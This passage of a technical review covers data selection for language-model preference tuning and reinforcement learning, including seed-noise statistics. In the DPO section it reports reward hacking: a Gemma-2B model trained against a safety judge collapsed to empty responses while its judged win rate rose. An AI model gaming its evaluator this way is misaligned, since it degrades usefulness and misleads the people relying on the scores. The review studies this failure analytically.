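
Oh and colleagues also measured each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after DPO. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, with DeBERTa as the judge, it won 97.9% of comparisons with the pre-DPO model, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. With active selection, it won 96.7% and its accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

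This can happen because DPO trains the model toward responses the judge scores higher, and the same judge then computes the win rate. If the judge gives high scores to a kind of bad response, training makes that response more common and the win rate rises. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a safety reward model, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and to four after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to more than 70%. Beaver may have scored empty responses higher because they contain nothing harmful.

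A stronger judge seems to make this less likely but doesn't rule it out. With GPT-5 judges, average accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 points. With Skywork on UltraFeedback, it fell by more than nine points in five of the six combinations of model and selection method.

### Does active selection prevent collapse?

Gemma-2B gives the strongest evidence for active selection. After harmlessness training on random pairs, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With active selection, it rose by 0.1 points with Beaver and fell by 0.4 points with DeBERTa. The random results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points for Beaver. Two runs that lost almost nothing and a third that lost about 28 points would produce that average and standard deviation. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance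 in fragile models by filtering out the pairs that lead to such large drops.

The paper's other results make this less convincing. Active selection also prevented a large average drop for Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa on harmlessness, but it had three large drops on UltraFeedback. Across all 27 settings, average accuracy fell by more than nine points six times with random selection and three times with active selection. If most of these averages reflect a single failed run out of three, the difference could easily be due to chance. A developer can also guard against collapse more directly by checking benchmark scores and response lengths during training.

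The study covers one active method, two source datasets and models of at most 7 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues did not test methods that choose pairs for diversity. They also used LoRA, which may behave differently from full training.

### Gains with a few hundred labels

Muldrew and colleagues used two older models, each with about 0.8 billion parameters. One wrote positive continuations of film reviews, and the other summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table gives win rates averaged over nine seeds, against the original model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

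| Task and number of labels | Random | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 |
| Reviews, 256 | 76 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews, 512 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews, 768 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries, 128 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Summaries, 256 | 55 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries, 384 | 55 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56 | 60 | 59 |

The random control was fair in labels and training settings, and nine seeds are more than most selection studies use. The formula predicts the lack of a clear gain at 128 labels. Before any preference tuning, the current model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the margin cannot rank the pairs.

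Random selection, the control, used less computation than the margin and entropy methods. Choosing 128 pairs of summaries required generating 4,096 responses with the margin rule but only 256 with random selection. Adding an entropy ranking required about 65,000 more responses. Muldrew and colleagues accept this difference because they assume labels are the main expense.

The difference in label budgets may explain part of the conflict with Oh and colleagues, whose settings imply about 10,000 labels per run, but the evidence is mixed. As labels were added, the margin rule's lead shrank from six points to two on reviews but grew on summaries. Stronger starting models could also explain the conflict, and Oh and colleagues favour this explanation. Muldrew and colleagues did not report general benchmarks either, so their models could have lost some ability without it showing in the win rates.

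### Choosing among pairs that already have labels

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains, but for a different problem. Its method, BeeS, selects from pairs that are already labeled. It computes two margins for each pair, each equal to the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. The external margin comes from the Skywork reward model, and the implicit margin from a 3-billion-parameter model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs.

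BeeS converts each margin to a probability pᵢ that the label is right, then combines them:

P = Π pᵢ / (Π pᵢ + Π (1 − pᵢ))

Two probabilities of 0.9 give a combined 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69. The method therefore favours pairs whose labels both sources support. Deng and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets and trained Llama-3.2-3B on them. These are the win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge:

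| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Highest external margin | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Highest implicit margin | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Each margin on its own did worse than random selection on one dataset, but BeeS did better than random selection on all three. With 8-billion-parameter models and 6,000 pairs, BeeS beat random selection by 4.9 to 10.1 points on AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate.

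The random subsets had the same number of pairs and the same training settings as the BeeS subsets, but BeeS used the labels of the entire pool. Choosing 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback required about 61,000 labels. A developer who had to buy those labels would save training time but not labelling costs. BeeS also benefited from the outside reward model, which random selection did not use.

Shared training settings may have favoured BeeS too. Training loss fell fastest on its pairs, so random pairs might have needed a higher learning rate or more epochs to reach their best result. Deng and colleagues did not tune each method separately or repeat their runs. These omissions are unlikely to explain a 37-point lead on Reddit summaries, but they matter more for the smaller leads.

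The table also shows a problem for active selection. Muldrew and colleagues ignore the sign of the margin because they don't yet know the label, but Deng and colleagues found that large positive and large negative margins have opposite effects. A large negative margin can mean that the model is wrong, which makes the pair useful, or that the label is wrong, which makes it harmful. Muldrew and colleagues used fresh labels from GPT-4, which gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when asked twice. Older datasets with noisier labels may contain far more harmful pairs.

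*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap (2025)* recommends the opposite choice. It selects pairs with small implicit gaps because they produce larger gradients, and reports that training on 10% of the data this way matched training on all of it. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, however, pairs with implicit margins near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets. A developer who can't tell which result applies to a new dataset risks choosing pairs from the wrong end of the ranking, and random selection avoids that risk.

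### Filtering prompts by their worst responses

In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) select prompts instead of pairs. Their method, RIP, has the model write 64 responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. It keeps the prompt if the worst response is fairly long and has a fairly high score, and the gap between the two scores is small. They reason that unclear prompts tend to produce poor and inconsistent responses.

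RIP kept 4,538 of 20,000 WildChat prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on these prompts reached a length-adjusted win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 48.4% when trained on all 20,000. RIP also led by 5.2 points on Arena-Hard and 4.1 on WildBench, another test built from real user requests. Yu and colleagues also report that RIP beat unfiltered prompts at every training-set size, which is close to a comparison with random subsets.

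The comparison with all 20,000 prompts is the fairer one for labels, because both methods need 1.28 million scores. RIP has to score 64 responses to every prompt before it can reject any. It therefore outperformed the unfiltered set with the same amount of scoring and less training. RIP did get more tuning, since Yu and colleagues tried several cutoffs for each of the three measures. But they reused the 8-billion-parameter model's cutoffs for a 70-billion-parameter model and gained 13.4 points on AlpacaEval, so the extra tuning probably explains little of the result.

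RIP may be a poor choice for safety training. About 12% of the original prompts were potentially unsafe, and the filter removed essentially all of them, because refusals tend to be short and receive low scores. The remaining prompts give a model almost no training in refusing. None of the three benchmarks tests refusal, and Yu and colleagues leave safety evaluation to future work.

### Choosing from a more varied pool

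The strongest recent claim for active selection comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collect responses to each prompt from 30 models of different sizes and families. An ensemble of small networks predicts each response's reward r and its uncertainty s. One of their two new methods, DeltaUCB, labels the pair that maximizes

(r₁ − r₂) + c(s₁ + s₂)

where c is a constant. This favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, as well as responses whose quality is uncertain. After each batch, the new labels improve the predictions for the next one.

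Melikidze and colleagues report that their methods match or beat earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Their random control labelled two responses to each of the same prompts, so it used as many labels as their methods did. They trained the same base model on each dataset and tested it on AlpacaEval and on mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness, which makes a loss of ability easier to notice. However, a language model provided the labels, so the savings with human annotators remain untested.

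These results do not necessarily contradict those of Oh and colleagues. In their experiments, all the responses came from the model being trained, so the responses in most pairs were probably similar in quality and a selection method had few large differences to find. A pool of responses from 30 models contains much larger differences, which a random pair will often miss. However, active selection from this pool requires generating 30 responses per prompt, while a random baseline needs only two. The extra generation is easier to justify when each label requires a specialist's time.

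## Choosing prompts for reinforcement learning

RLVR needs no preference labels, so most of its resources go to generating rollouts. Many rollouts produce no training signal, which makes prompt selection look more promising here than in instruction tuning. But a large controlled comparison found no method that clearly beats uniform random sampling. Other studies report large savings in rollouts and training time, though the size of the savings depends on what each study counts and which baseline it uses.

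### Why some prompts teach nothing

Most of these studies train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the AI company DeepSeek. Like the Olmo 3 recipe, it compares each rollout's reward r with the group's average, but it also scales the difference to get the rollout's advantage:

A = (r − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). With five rollouts, this gives:

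| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Sum of absolute advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 4.0 |
| 2 of 5 | 1.22 | −0.82 | 4.9 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.82 | −1.22 | 4.9 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.50 | −2.00 | 4.0 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all five rollouts succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The four rows with one to four successes differ much less from one another than from these two cases. By this measure, avoiding prompts whose rollouts all receive the same reward matters more than finding prompts with a solve rate of exactly 50%.

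Rollouts on a prompt of suitable difficulty can also be wasted if they all get the same reward by chance. With five rollouts, this happens about 6% of the time if the model has a 50% chance of solving the prompt, and 59% of the time if it has a 10% chance. Sixteen rollouts would reduce the 59% to about 19%, but would take more than three times as much generation.

### Selecting before or after generation

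A method can choose prompts before the model generates rollouts or filter the rollouts afterwards. Only choosing prompts beforehand can save generation time, which usually makes up most of the training time. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a training step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generating the rollouts took 320 seconds and computing the gradients took 36.

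Dynamic Sampling, a common baseline from the DAPO training recipe, filters prompts after generating rollouts. It samples more prompts than it needs, discards the groups with identical rewards, which have zero advantages, and trains on the rest. Suppose half of all prompts produce such groups and a batch holds 256 prompts. Uniform sampling then trains on about 128 useful groups per step, while Dynamic Sampling generates rollouts for about 512 prompts to get 256. The model learns more per step, but the number of useful groups per rollout is the same.

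A method that chooses prompts before generation can improve that ratio if it predicts difficulty well, but the gain from avoiding zero-advantage prompts alone is limited. If 40% of uniformly sampled prompts have zero advantage, a perfect predictor could get the same number of useful groups with 40% fewer rollouts. To save more, it would also have to find the most valuable of the useful prompts.

### Eight methods against uniform sampling

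In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 training configurations with the same GRPO settings. They used 15,000 prompts, split equally among mathematics, logic and science, and generated five rollouts per prompt for 300 steps. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-base with each configuration on the same 12 random seeds, for 156 runs in total. The overall score covers 12 benchmarks and weights the three domains equally.

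Uniform sampling raised the score by 7.76 points, from 42.01 to 49.77, so the model had room to learn. The table compares eight other methods with uniform sampling. The first four select which responses to train on, and the last four change how much each response or token counts.

| Method | Difference from uniform | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep prompts with middling solve rates | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
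| Keep the half of each group with the most varied rewards | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| Keep three of five responses, by reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| Keep the half of the batch with the largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| Give improbable tokens less weight | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| Give large advantages more weight (power rule) | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
| Give large advantages more weight (exponential rule) | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
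| Double the weight of middling rewards | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |

Every interval includes zero, and seven of the eight estimates are negative. For every method except the power rule, the interval's upper end is below one point, so a large benefit in this setting is unlikely. With the first three seeds, keeping the largest advantages looked like the best selection method, but with all 12 it scored below uniform sampling.

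The solve-rate filter may have been too strict. It keeps a prompt only if its solve rate is above 0.2 and below 0.8, which with five rollouts means two or three correct answers. It discards prompts with one or four correct answers, although their advantages are almost as large in total. The four selection methods also shrink the update, because they remove responses without giving the remaining ones more weight.

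### Mixtures, other models and controls

Three further configurations changed the proportions of mathematics, logic and science prompts during training. One favoured the domain with the lowest rewards, another domains with large advantages or few samples so far, and the third domains where rewards were changing fastest. They scored 0.45, 0.61 and 0.16 points higher than a fixed equal mixture, but the intervals for all three differences include zero.

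The fixed mixture scored 49.00. The uniform baseline in the main comparison also used equal thirds but scored 49.77, higher than any adaptive mixture. Liang and colleagues ran the mixture experiments separately, with their own control, and compare the mixtures only with that control. Still, the 0.77-point gap between the two nominally equivalent baselines is larger than any gain from adapting the mixture.

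With Llama-3.1-8B-base, uniform sampling raised the score from 10.87 to 21.12. The solve-rate filter scored 1.09 points lower than uniform sampling, selecting varied rewards 0.71 lower and selecting large advantages 0.26 lower, again with intervals that include zero. The other methods ranked differently than they had on Qwen. The power rule moved from seventh of the eight methods to second, while the exponential rule, which had nearly matched uniform sampling on Qwen, scored 2.5 points below it.

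Smaller experiments with three seeds gave no consistent winner either. The solve-rate filter trailed uniform sampling by about 0.8 points on the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models and led by 1.2 points on the 14-billion-parameter model. Selecting prompts with varied rewards did worse than uniform sampling on all five models tested.

Selection could affect the results simply by reducing training, so Liang and colleagues ran controls on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One control removed the same number of prompts or responses at random. Another continued training until the model had used at least as many tokens in its updates as the 300-step baseline. They also tried milder or stricter versions of each method.

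| Method | As designed | Random removal | Matched update tokens | Other strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling solve rates | 53.8 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 54.5 |
| Most varied rewards | 53.4 | 50.9 | 54.6 | 54.3, 52.3 |
| Largest advantages | 52.9 | 52.3 | 51.6 | 53.4, 53.4 |

Neither the choice of responses nor the number of update tokens nor the strength of the filter explains the results for all three methods. With only three seeds and standard deviations of up to four points, most of the differences in score could be noise. The largest is the 2.5-point lead of varied rewards over random removal, but the scores for random removal themselves varied by 3.2 points.

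In a separate analysis of five mathematics benchmarks, selecting by reward per token shortened responses by about 5% while accuracy stayed almost the same as the baseline (72.21% against 72.19%).

All eight methods in the main comparison act after the rollouts are generated, so they could improve accuracy but not reduce the number of rollouts. The adaptive mixtures act earlier, but they choose among three broad domains, not individual prompts. DataFlex-RL is therefore strong evidence against expecting higher accuracy from these methods at the same number of rollouts. It does not test whether a good predictor could reach the same accuracy with fewer rollouts, and Liang and colleagues leave open whether longer training or other settings would help.

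### Predicting difficulty before generation

*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind, called GPS. A small model estimates how likely the model being trained is to solve each prompt in the pool. GPS picks prompts with estimates close to 50% and favours varied batches that differ from the previous one. The small model learns from the results of all earlier prompts together, so it can also rate prompts that the model being trained has not yet attempted.

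They trained two reasoning models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The table shows the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the total training time.

| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B hours | 7B accuracy | 7B hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 54.9 | 16 | 65.5 | 40 |
| Dynamic Sampling | 56.5 | 30 | 67.0 | 77 |
| GPS | 56.5 | 16 | 67.4 | 49 |

GPS beat uniform sampling by 1.6 and 1.9 points, and by 4.1 to 5.7 points on a number puzzle. The accuracy table gives no variation between training runs, so it is hard to tell how repeatable the smaller gains are. GPS also needed up to 69% fewer rollouts than Dynamic Sampling. This saving is easier to accept because GPS does not generate rollouts for the prompts it rejects.

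In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) combine past results with a check on the current model. They found that gradients were largest for prompts of intermediate difficulty whose responses had high entropy. Many prompts moved in or out of this useful group between steps 500 and 1,000, so past results were an unreliable guide.

HIVE first uses past rewards and entropies to draw a set of candidates, with a lower chance for prompts that have repeatedly produced identical rewards. The current model then processes each candidate without generating an answer, and HIVE keeps the half with the higher entropy. This check took 0.82 seconds per step, while generation took about 147 seconds.

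With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HIVE used 3.9 million rollouts and 85.8 hours, compared with 13.1 million rollouts and 198.4 hours for Dynamic Sampling. Its average accuracy was also higher, at 59.7% against 57.8%, but nearly all of that lead came from one of the six benchmarks. For each method, Wu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

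The main comparisons do not include uniform sampling, so they don't show how much HIVE saves over the simplest baseline. In the GPS experiments, Dynamic Sampling took about 1.9 times as long as uniform sampling with both models. HIVE was 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast as Dynamic Sampling across five models, so uniform sampling might have been about as fast as HIVE. It might also have been less accurate, as it was in the GPS experiments.

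Wu and colleagues tested whether the entropy check matters. When they replaced it with rankings by prompt length, rare words, mathematical symbols or formatting, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 48.8% to between 43.6% and 45.1%, with similar numbers of rollouts. Those rankings may be worse than random selection because they favour narrow kinds of prompts, so keeping a random half of the candidates would have been a better control.

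### Random controls for prompt subsets

Zhu and colleagues included a random control for their method, CROPI, which adapts gradient influence to reinforcement learning. Before training, the model writes several responses to every prompt. CROPI uses these stored responses to estimate each prompt's gradient for the current model and compares it with the gradient for a set of sample questions. It selects the best-matching 10% of the pool, trains on it for 200 steps, and selects again. The control follows the same schedule but draws a new random 10% each time.

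| Training prompts | Accuracy after 500 steps | Accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10%, redrawn every 200 steps | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Full pool | 68.0 | 69.4 |
| CROPI 10%, reselected every 200 steps | 69.5 | 70.3 |

CROPI beat the random control by 2.2 points at both checkpoints, so the influence scores seem to help. After 1,000 steps, it led training on the full pool by only 0.8 points. Training on the full pool is also random sampling, but it repeats prompts much less. If each step used 128 prompts, as in the timing test, 200 steps would go through a 10% subset more than five times, while 1,000 steps would go through the full pool of 47,000 prompts fewer than three times. As in the image-classification experiments, fresh random examples may be a stronger baseline than repeated ones.

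These accuracies are for the two benchmarks that supplied CROPI's sample questions, so CROPI is a targeted method, although Zhu and colleagues removed the sample questions from the test. On the four other benchmarks, CROPI trailed full-pool training slightly after 500 steps but led by 2.5 points after 1,000.

*Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains over random subsets. Its method, DEPO, first selects a varied and representative part of the pool, then measures solve rates and favours prompts of moderate difficulty. Three models trained on the 20% of prompts chosen this way scored 5.1 to 7.3 points higher than when trained on a random 20%, and came within 0.6 points of their scores when trained on the full pool.

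During training, DEPO can also skip rollouts for prompts whose recent responses had low entropy, while returning to prompts it has neglected. With 40% of the usual rollouts, it beat random skipping by 4.4 to 5.9 points. These are among the clearest results in favour of selection, because the random controls use the same number of training prompts and rollouts, but they do not show how much the random scores vary between draws. The random 20% lost 5.4 to 7.9 points relative to the full pool, while CROPI's random control lost only 1.4 points despite using half that share of the prompts.

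### When the best choice changes with the model

*CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) scores prompts without generating rollouts. It identifies 46 attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens, whose removal hurt the model's predictions more on hard mathematics than on simple arithmetic. A prompt's score measures how strongly these heads respond when the model reads it, corrected for length. Scoring takes one forward pass per problem, whereas estimating solve rates for the same pool took 65,912 generated responses.

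With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a varied pool of about 17,000 problems, training on the lowest-scoring 10% worked better than training on the highest-scoring problems. Over five seeds, the lowest-scoring 10% beat a random 10% by 2.0 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on Minerva (undergraduate science and mathematics) and 1.6 on OlympiadBench. It trailed the random 10% by 0.6 points on MATH-500 and by 1.6 on AIME 2024, the hardest test.

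The benefit disappeared on a narrower pool of Olympiad problems, where low-scoring, high-scoring and random subsets performed about equally well. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original pool, the highest-scoring problems worked best. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small model could rarely solve the low-scoring problems, so more of its rollouts had zero advantage. This experiment used three seeds and had standard deviations of up to 4.5 points, so the reversal could also be partly due to chance.

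Two controls also make the 7-billion-parameter result less certain. In one, Chen and colleagues computed the score from 46 randomly chosen heads instead of the reasoning heads and selected the highest-scoring problems. This subset beat random selection by 1.8 points on GSM8K, almost as much as the subset chosen with the reasoning heads, though results varied widely between seeds.

The other control trained on the full pool instead of a random 10%. Both controls ran for 1,000 steps and covered about 1,000 randomly chosen problems, so they should be almost equivalent. Yet the random 10% scored 2.1 points higher on Minerva. Differences of two or three points on that benchmark may therefore be weak evidence about the selection method.

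The share of prompts with zero advantages is not enough to predict which training set will work best. At the end of training, about 7% of the prompts in LIMR, an existing selection of Olympiad problems, had zero advantages, compared with 28% for the low-scoring subset and 40% for random selection. LIMR also had the highest training rewards, but it trailed the low-scoring subset on GSM8K, Minerva and OlympiadBench. LIMR came from a different pool, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection.

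### Steps, rollouts, tokens and hours

A method's advantage can look very different depending on whether a study counts steps, rollouts or hours.

| Method and baseline | Reported saving | Saving in hours |
|---|---|---|
| CROPI against the full pool, 1.5B model | 2.7 times fewer steps | 2.2 times less time |
| HIVE against Dynamic Sampling, 7B model | 3.4 times fewer rollouts | 2.3 times less time |
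| DEPO against the full pool, 7B Qwen reasoning model | 2.5 times fewer rollouts | 1.8 times less time |

HIVE reduces total time less than it reduces rollouts, because model updates and other work still took about 46 hours, almost the same as with Dynamic Sampling. CROPI takes 1.2 hours to select prompts for every 5.2 hours of training.

The ranking of methods can also change when they are compared by training time instead of steps. In the GPS experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, Dynamic Sampling beat uniform sampling after the same number of steps but took almost twice as long. GPS reached the highest accuracy but took nine hours longer than uniform sampling. Qu and colleagues attribute the extra time to longer responses, which a count of rollouts does not measure. They report that GPS learned 1.4 to 2.0 times as fast as uniform sampling per step. Adjusted for the extra time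 per step in this experiment, that would be about 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast per hour.

Counting tokens would account for longer responses only if the count included every token the model generates. In DataFlex-RL, the control that matched the number of tokens used for updates had to train for longer and therefore generate more rollouts, which made total compute less equal.

Work done before training is the easiest to leave out. CROPI's selection time includes the gradient calculations but not the time the original model takes to generate responses to all 47,000 prompts. At the speed of generation during training, with 128 prompts per step, this would add roughly eight or nine hours. After 24 hours, CROPI led full-pool training by 0.6 points. If that comparison also leaves out the initial responses, including them would make the two methods about equal. Generating all the responses at once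 might take less time, and several training runs could share them.

DEPO's rollout counts have a similar gap. They are 100% for both the random subset and the DEPO subset, but DEPO had to generate extra responses to measure solve rates, so the counts appear to cover only training.

In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) train on just two prompts, a hard one that the model occasionally solves and an easy one that it occasionally gets wrong. They choose these prompts by first estimating solve rates for a set of candidates. They state that they leave this probing out of the compute budgets they compare, and they describe it as small compared with training.

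How much probing adds to the total number of rollouts depends on the training set-up. The two source datasets contain about 1,240 prompts, so eight attempts at each would take about 9,900 rollouts. If each of the 500 updates used only two prompts with eight rollouts each, training would take 8,000 rollouts, fewer than probing. But Pang and colleagues also describe copying the two prompts to fill a larger batch. With a batch of 128 prompts, training would take 512,000 rollouts, and probing would add only about 2%.

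The pair of prompts that Pang and colleagues selected did not clearly help by itself. They measured how often the model solved an AIME 2025 problem at least once in eight attempts. Before any training, the rate was 21.5%. After training with ordinary GRPO, it was 16.3% for their pair and 16.8% for two prompts chosen because their past accuracy had varied most. With a modified version of GRPO, their pair reached 22.2%.

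## Run-to-run noise and statistical tests

Many reported leads over random selection are only one or two points, and retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its score by as much. Researchers therefore need to know how much scores vary by chance before they can credit a lead to a selection method.

### Four sources of variation

Four things could have turned out differently in any comparison with a random baseline:

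- the subset, because another random draw would contain other examples
- the training seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any added parameters
- the model's answers, if it samples them at random during evaluation
- the test questions, which are a limited sample of all the questions the benchmark could have contained

An error bar covers only some of these, depending on what the researchers repeated:

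| What the researchers repeat | Variation covered | Variation missed |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the subset, training and testing | Subset, training seed, sampled answers | Questions |
| Training on a fixed subset and testing | Training seed, sampled answers | Subset, questions |
| Testing one trained model | Sampled answers | Subset, training seed, questions |
| Nothing (they use the spread of scores across questions) | Sampled answers, questions | Subset, training seed |

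In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), each seed changes both the random subset and the training order, so the error bars include noise from both but can't separate them. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) trains and evaluates each of its main models only once. For one dataset, it repeats the judging three times and, separately, the training three times. Win rates were stable when only the judging was repeated, but that check doesn't measure training noise.

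*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which used random subsets of web text for pretraining, is one of the few papers to measure variation between draws and between training seeds separately. With a 1.34-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 0.26 points between draws and 0.41 between training seeds. With a 3.33-billion-parameter model, it was 0.45 between draws and 0.09 between training seeds. Each figure comes from three runs, so the change in which source is larger may be due to chance. If the two sources are independent, their combined standard deviation is just under 0.5 points for both models. The paper's own filter always picks the same subset, so its scores vary with the training seed but not between draws.

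Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources that arise during evaluation. If A is the model's score on question x, then

Var(A) = Var_x(E[A | x]) + E_x(Var[A | x])

The first term, data noise, comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and only more questions can reduce it. The second term, prediction noise, comes from the model answering the same question differently each time, and averaging several answers reduces it.

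Repeating the training does not reveal data noise, because every run is tested on the same questions. Wang's example is two models that each give the same answers every time and get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeated tests would show the same two-point lead. But with 100 new questions, each model's score would typically move by about five points, so the lead is weak evidence that one model is better in general.

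### How many runs a one-point difference needs

The five random draws by Xia and colleagues show how large the noise can be. For Qwen2-7B trained on 10,000 OpenHermes examples, the average scores were 57.04, 59.26, 58.29, 57.83 and 58.12. Their mean is 58.11 and their standard deviation s is 0.80. To detect a true difference d between two methods, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

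runs. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a one-point difference, n is about ten. A correction for small samples raises it to 11 or 12, and detecting half a point would take about four times as many runs.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval for s is 0.48 to 2.31, so the required number of runs could be anywhere from 4 to 84. If the true standard deviation is the same for every combination of model and pool, all 20 random draws of this size can be combined, which gives a standard deviation of 0.73 and a requirement of 5 to 19 runs.

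Individual benchmarks can be much noisier than the average. In the same five OpenHermes runs, the standard deviation was 0.4 points on MMLU but 1.8 on both HumanEval and the strict version of IFEval. Detecting a one-point gain on HumanEval or strict IFEval would take about 50 runs per method.

Other recent training experiments are at least as noisy. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve language models, most standard deviations over three training seeds were between one and three points, and the largest was 6.9. With a standard deviation of one to three points, detecting a one-point difference would take 16 to about 140 runs per method.

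In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek fine-tuning experiments, changing the seed moved the score by up to 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per method, which was more than they could run. Two of their three runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7, partly because the model from that run did not answer in the requested format 41% of the time. When noise comes from occasional failures like this, the formula for the number of seeds is less reliable, and two or three runs may not include a failure.

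### Matched seeds and matched questions

With matched seeds, researchers run the method and the baseline on the same set of seeds, calculate the difference for each seed, and base the interval on the spread of those differences. This helps if a seed that is lucky for one is also lucky for the other. If the correlation between their scores is ρ and both have standard deviation s, the number of seeds needed is

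n = 2(1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

With a correlation of 0.5, the OpenHermes example needs about five runs per method instead of about ten, or about seven instead of 11 or 12 with the small-sample correction. Pairing does not help if the correlation is zero.

Matching seeds does not guarantee a useful correlation. The intervals that Liang and colleagues report for their eight reinforcement learning methods imply correlations with uniform sampling that range from about −0.6 to 0.5 and average close to zero. Reinforcement learning runs with the same seed probably diverge quickly because each model soon generates different rollouts. Supervised runs with the same seed also share less than it may seem, because they cannot train on the same examples in the same order if their subsets differ.

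*An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection* (2026) also compares methods using the same seeds. On one of its medical tests, selecting by entropy beat random selection by 9.1 points with one seed and 0.8 with another, and lost by 3.3 with the third. A researcher who ran only the first of these seeds could have reported a large improvement. Across the three seeds, the differences between the two methods have a larger standard deviation than either method's scores.

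Comparing two models question by question is more dependable, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Wang works through the example of HumanEval, with its 164 problems and two models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
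| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing by question requires no extra training, only the score on each question. It can show that one trained model is better than another, but repeated training is still needed to show that the selection method behind it would win again with a new seed.

### What the Mann–Whitney tests measured

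Xia and colleagues use Mann–Whitney tests to support their finding that few methods beat random selection. This test compares every score in one group with every score in another and counts how often the first is higher. They test whether each method's scores "on different test tasks" are greater than those of random selection. They report 24 p-values, all above the usual threshold of 0.05, and conclude that no method's results are greater than random.

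The test suits repeated measurements of the same quantity, but here each group mixes scores from different benchmarks. In the OpenHermes runs with Qwen2-7B, random selection averaged 83 on GSM8K and 36 on strict IFEval. When the test compares scores across these benchmarks, a method's GSM8K score nearly always beats random selection's IFEval score, and its IFEval score nearly always loses to random selection's GSM8K score, however good the method is.

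The test has little power with only six scores per method. If a method scored exactly five points above the random average on all six measures, its scores would beat the six random averages in 23 of the 36 possible pairings, compared with 18 expected by chance, and the p-value would be 0.24. Comparing its scores with all 30 individual random scores would give a p-value of about 0.15. The test would not detect this improvement, even though it would be larger than any in the study.

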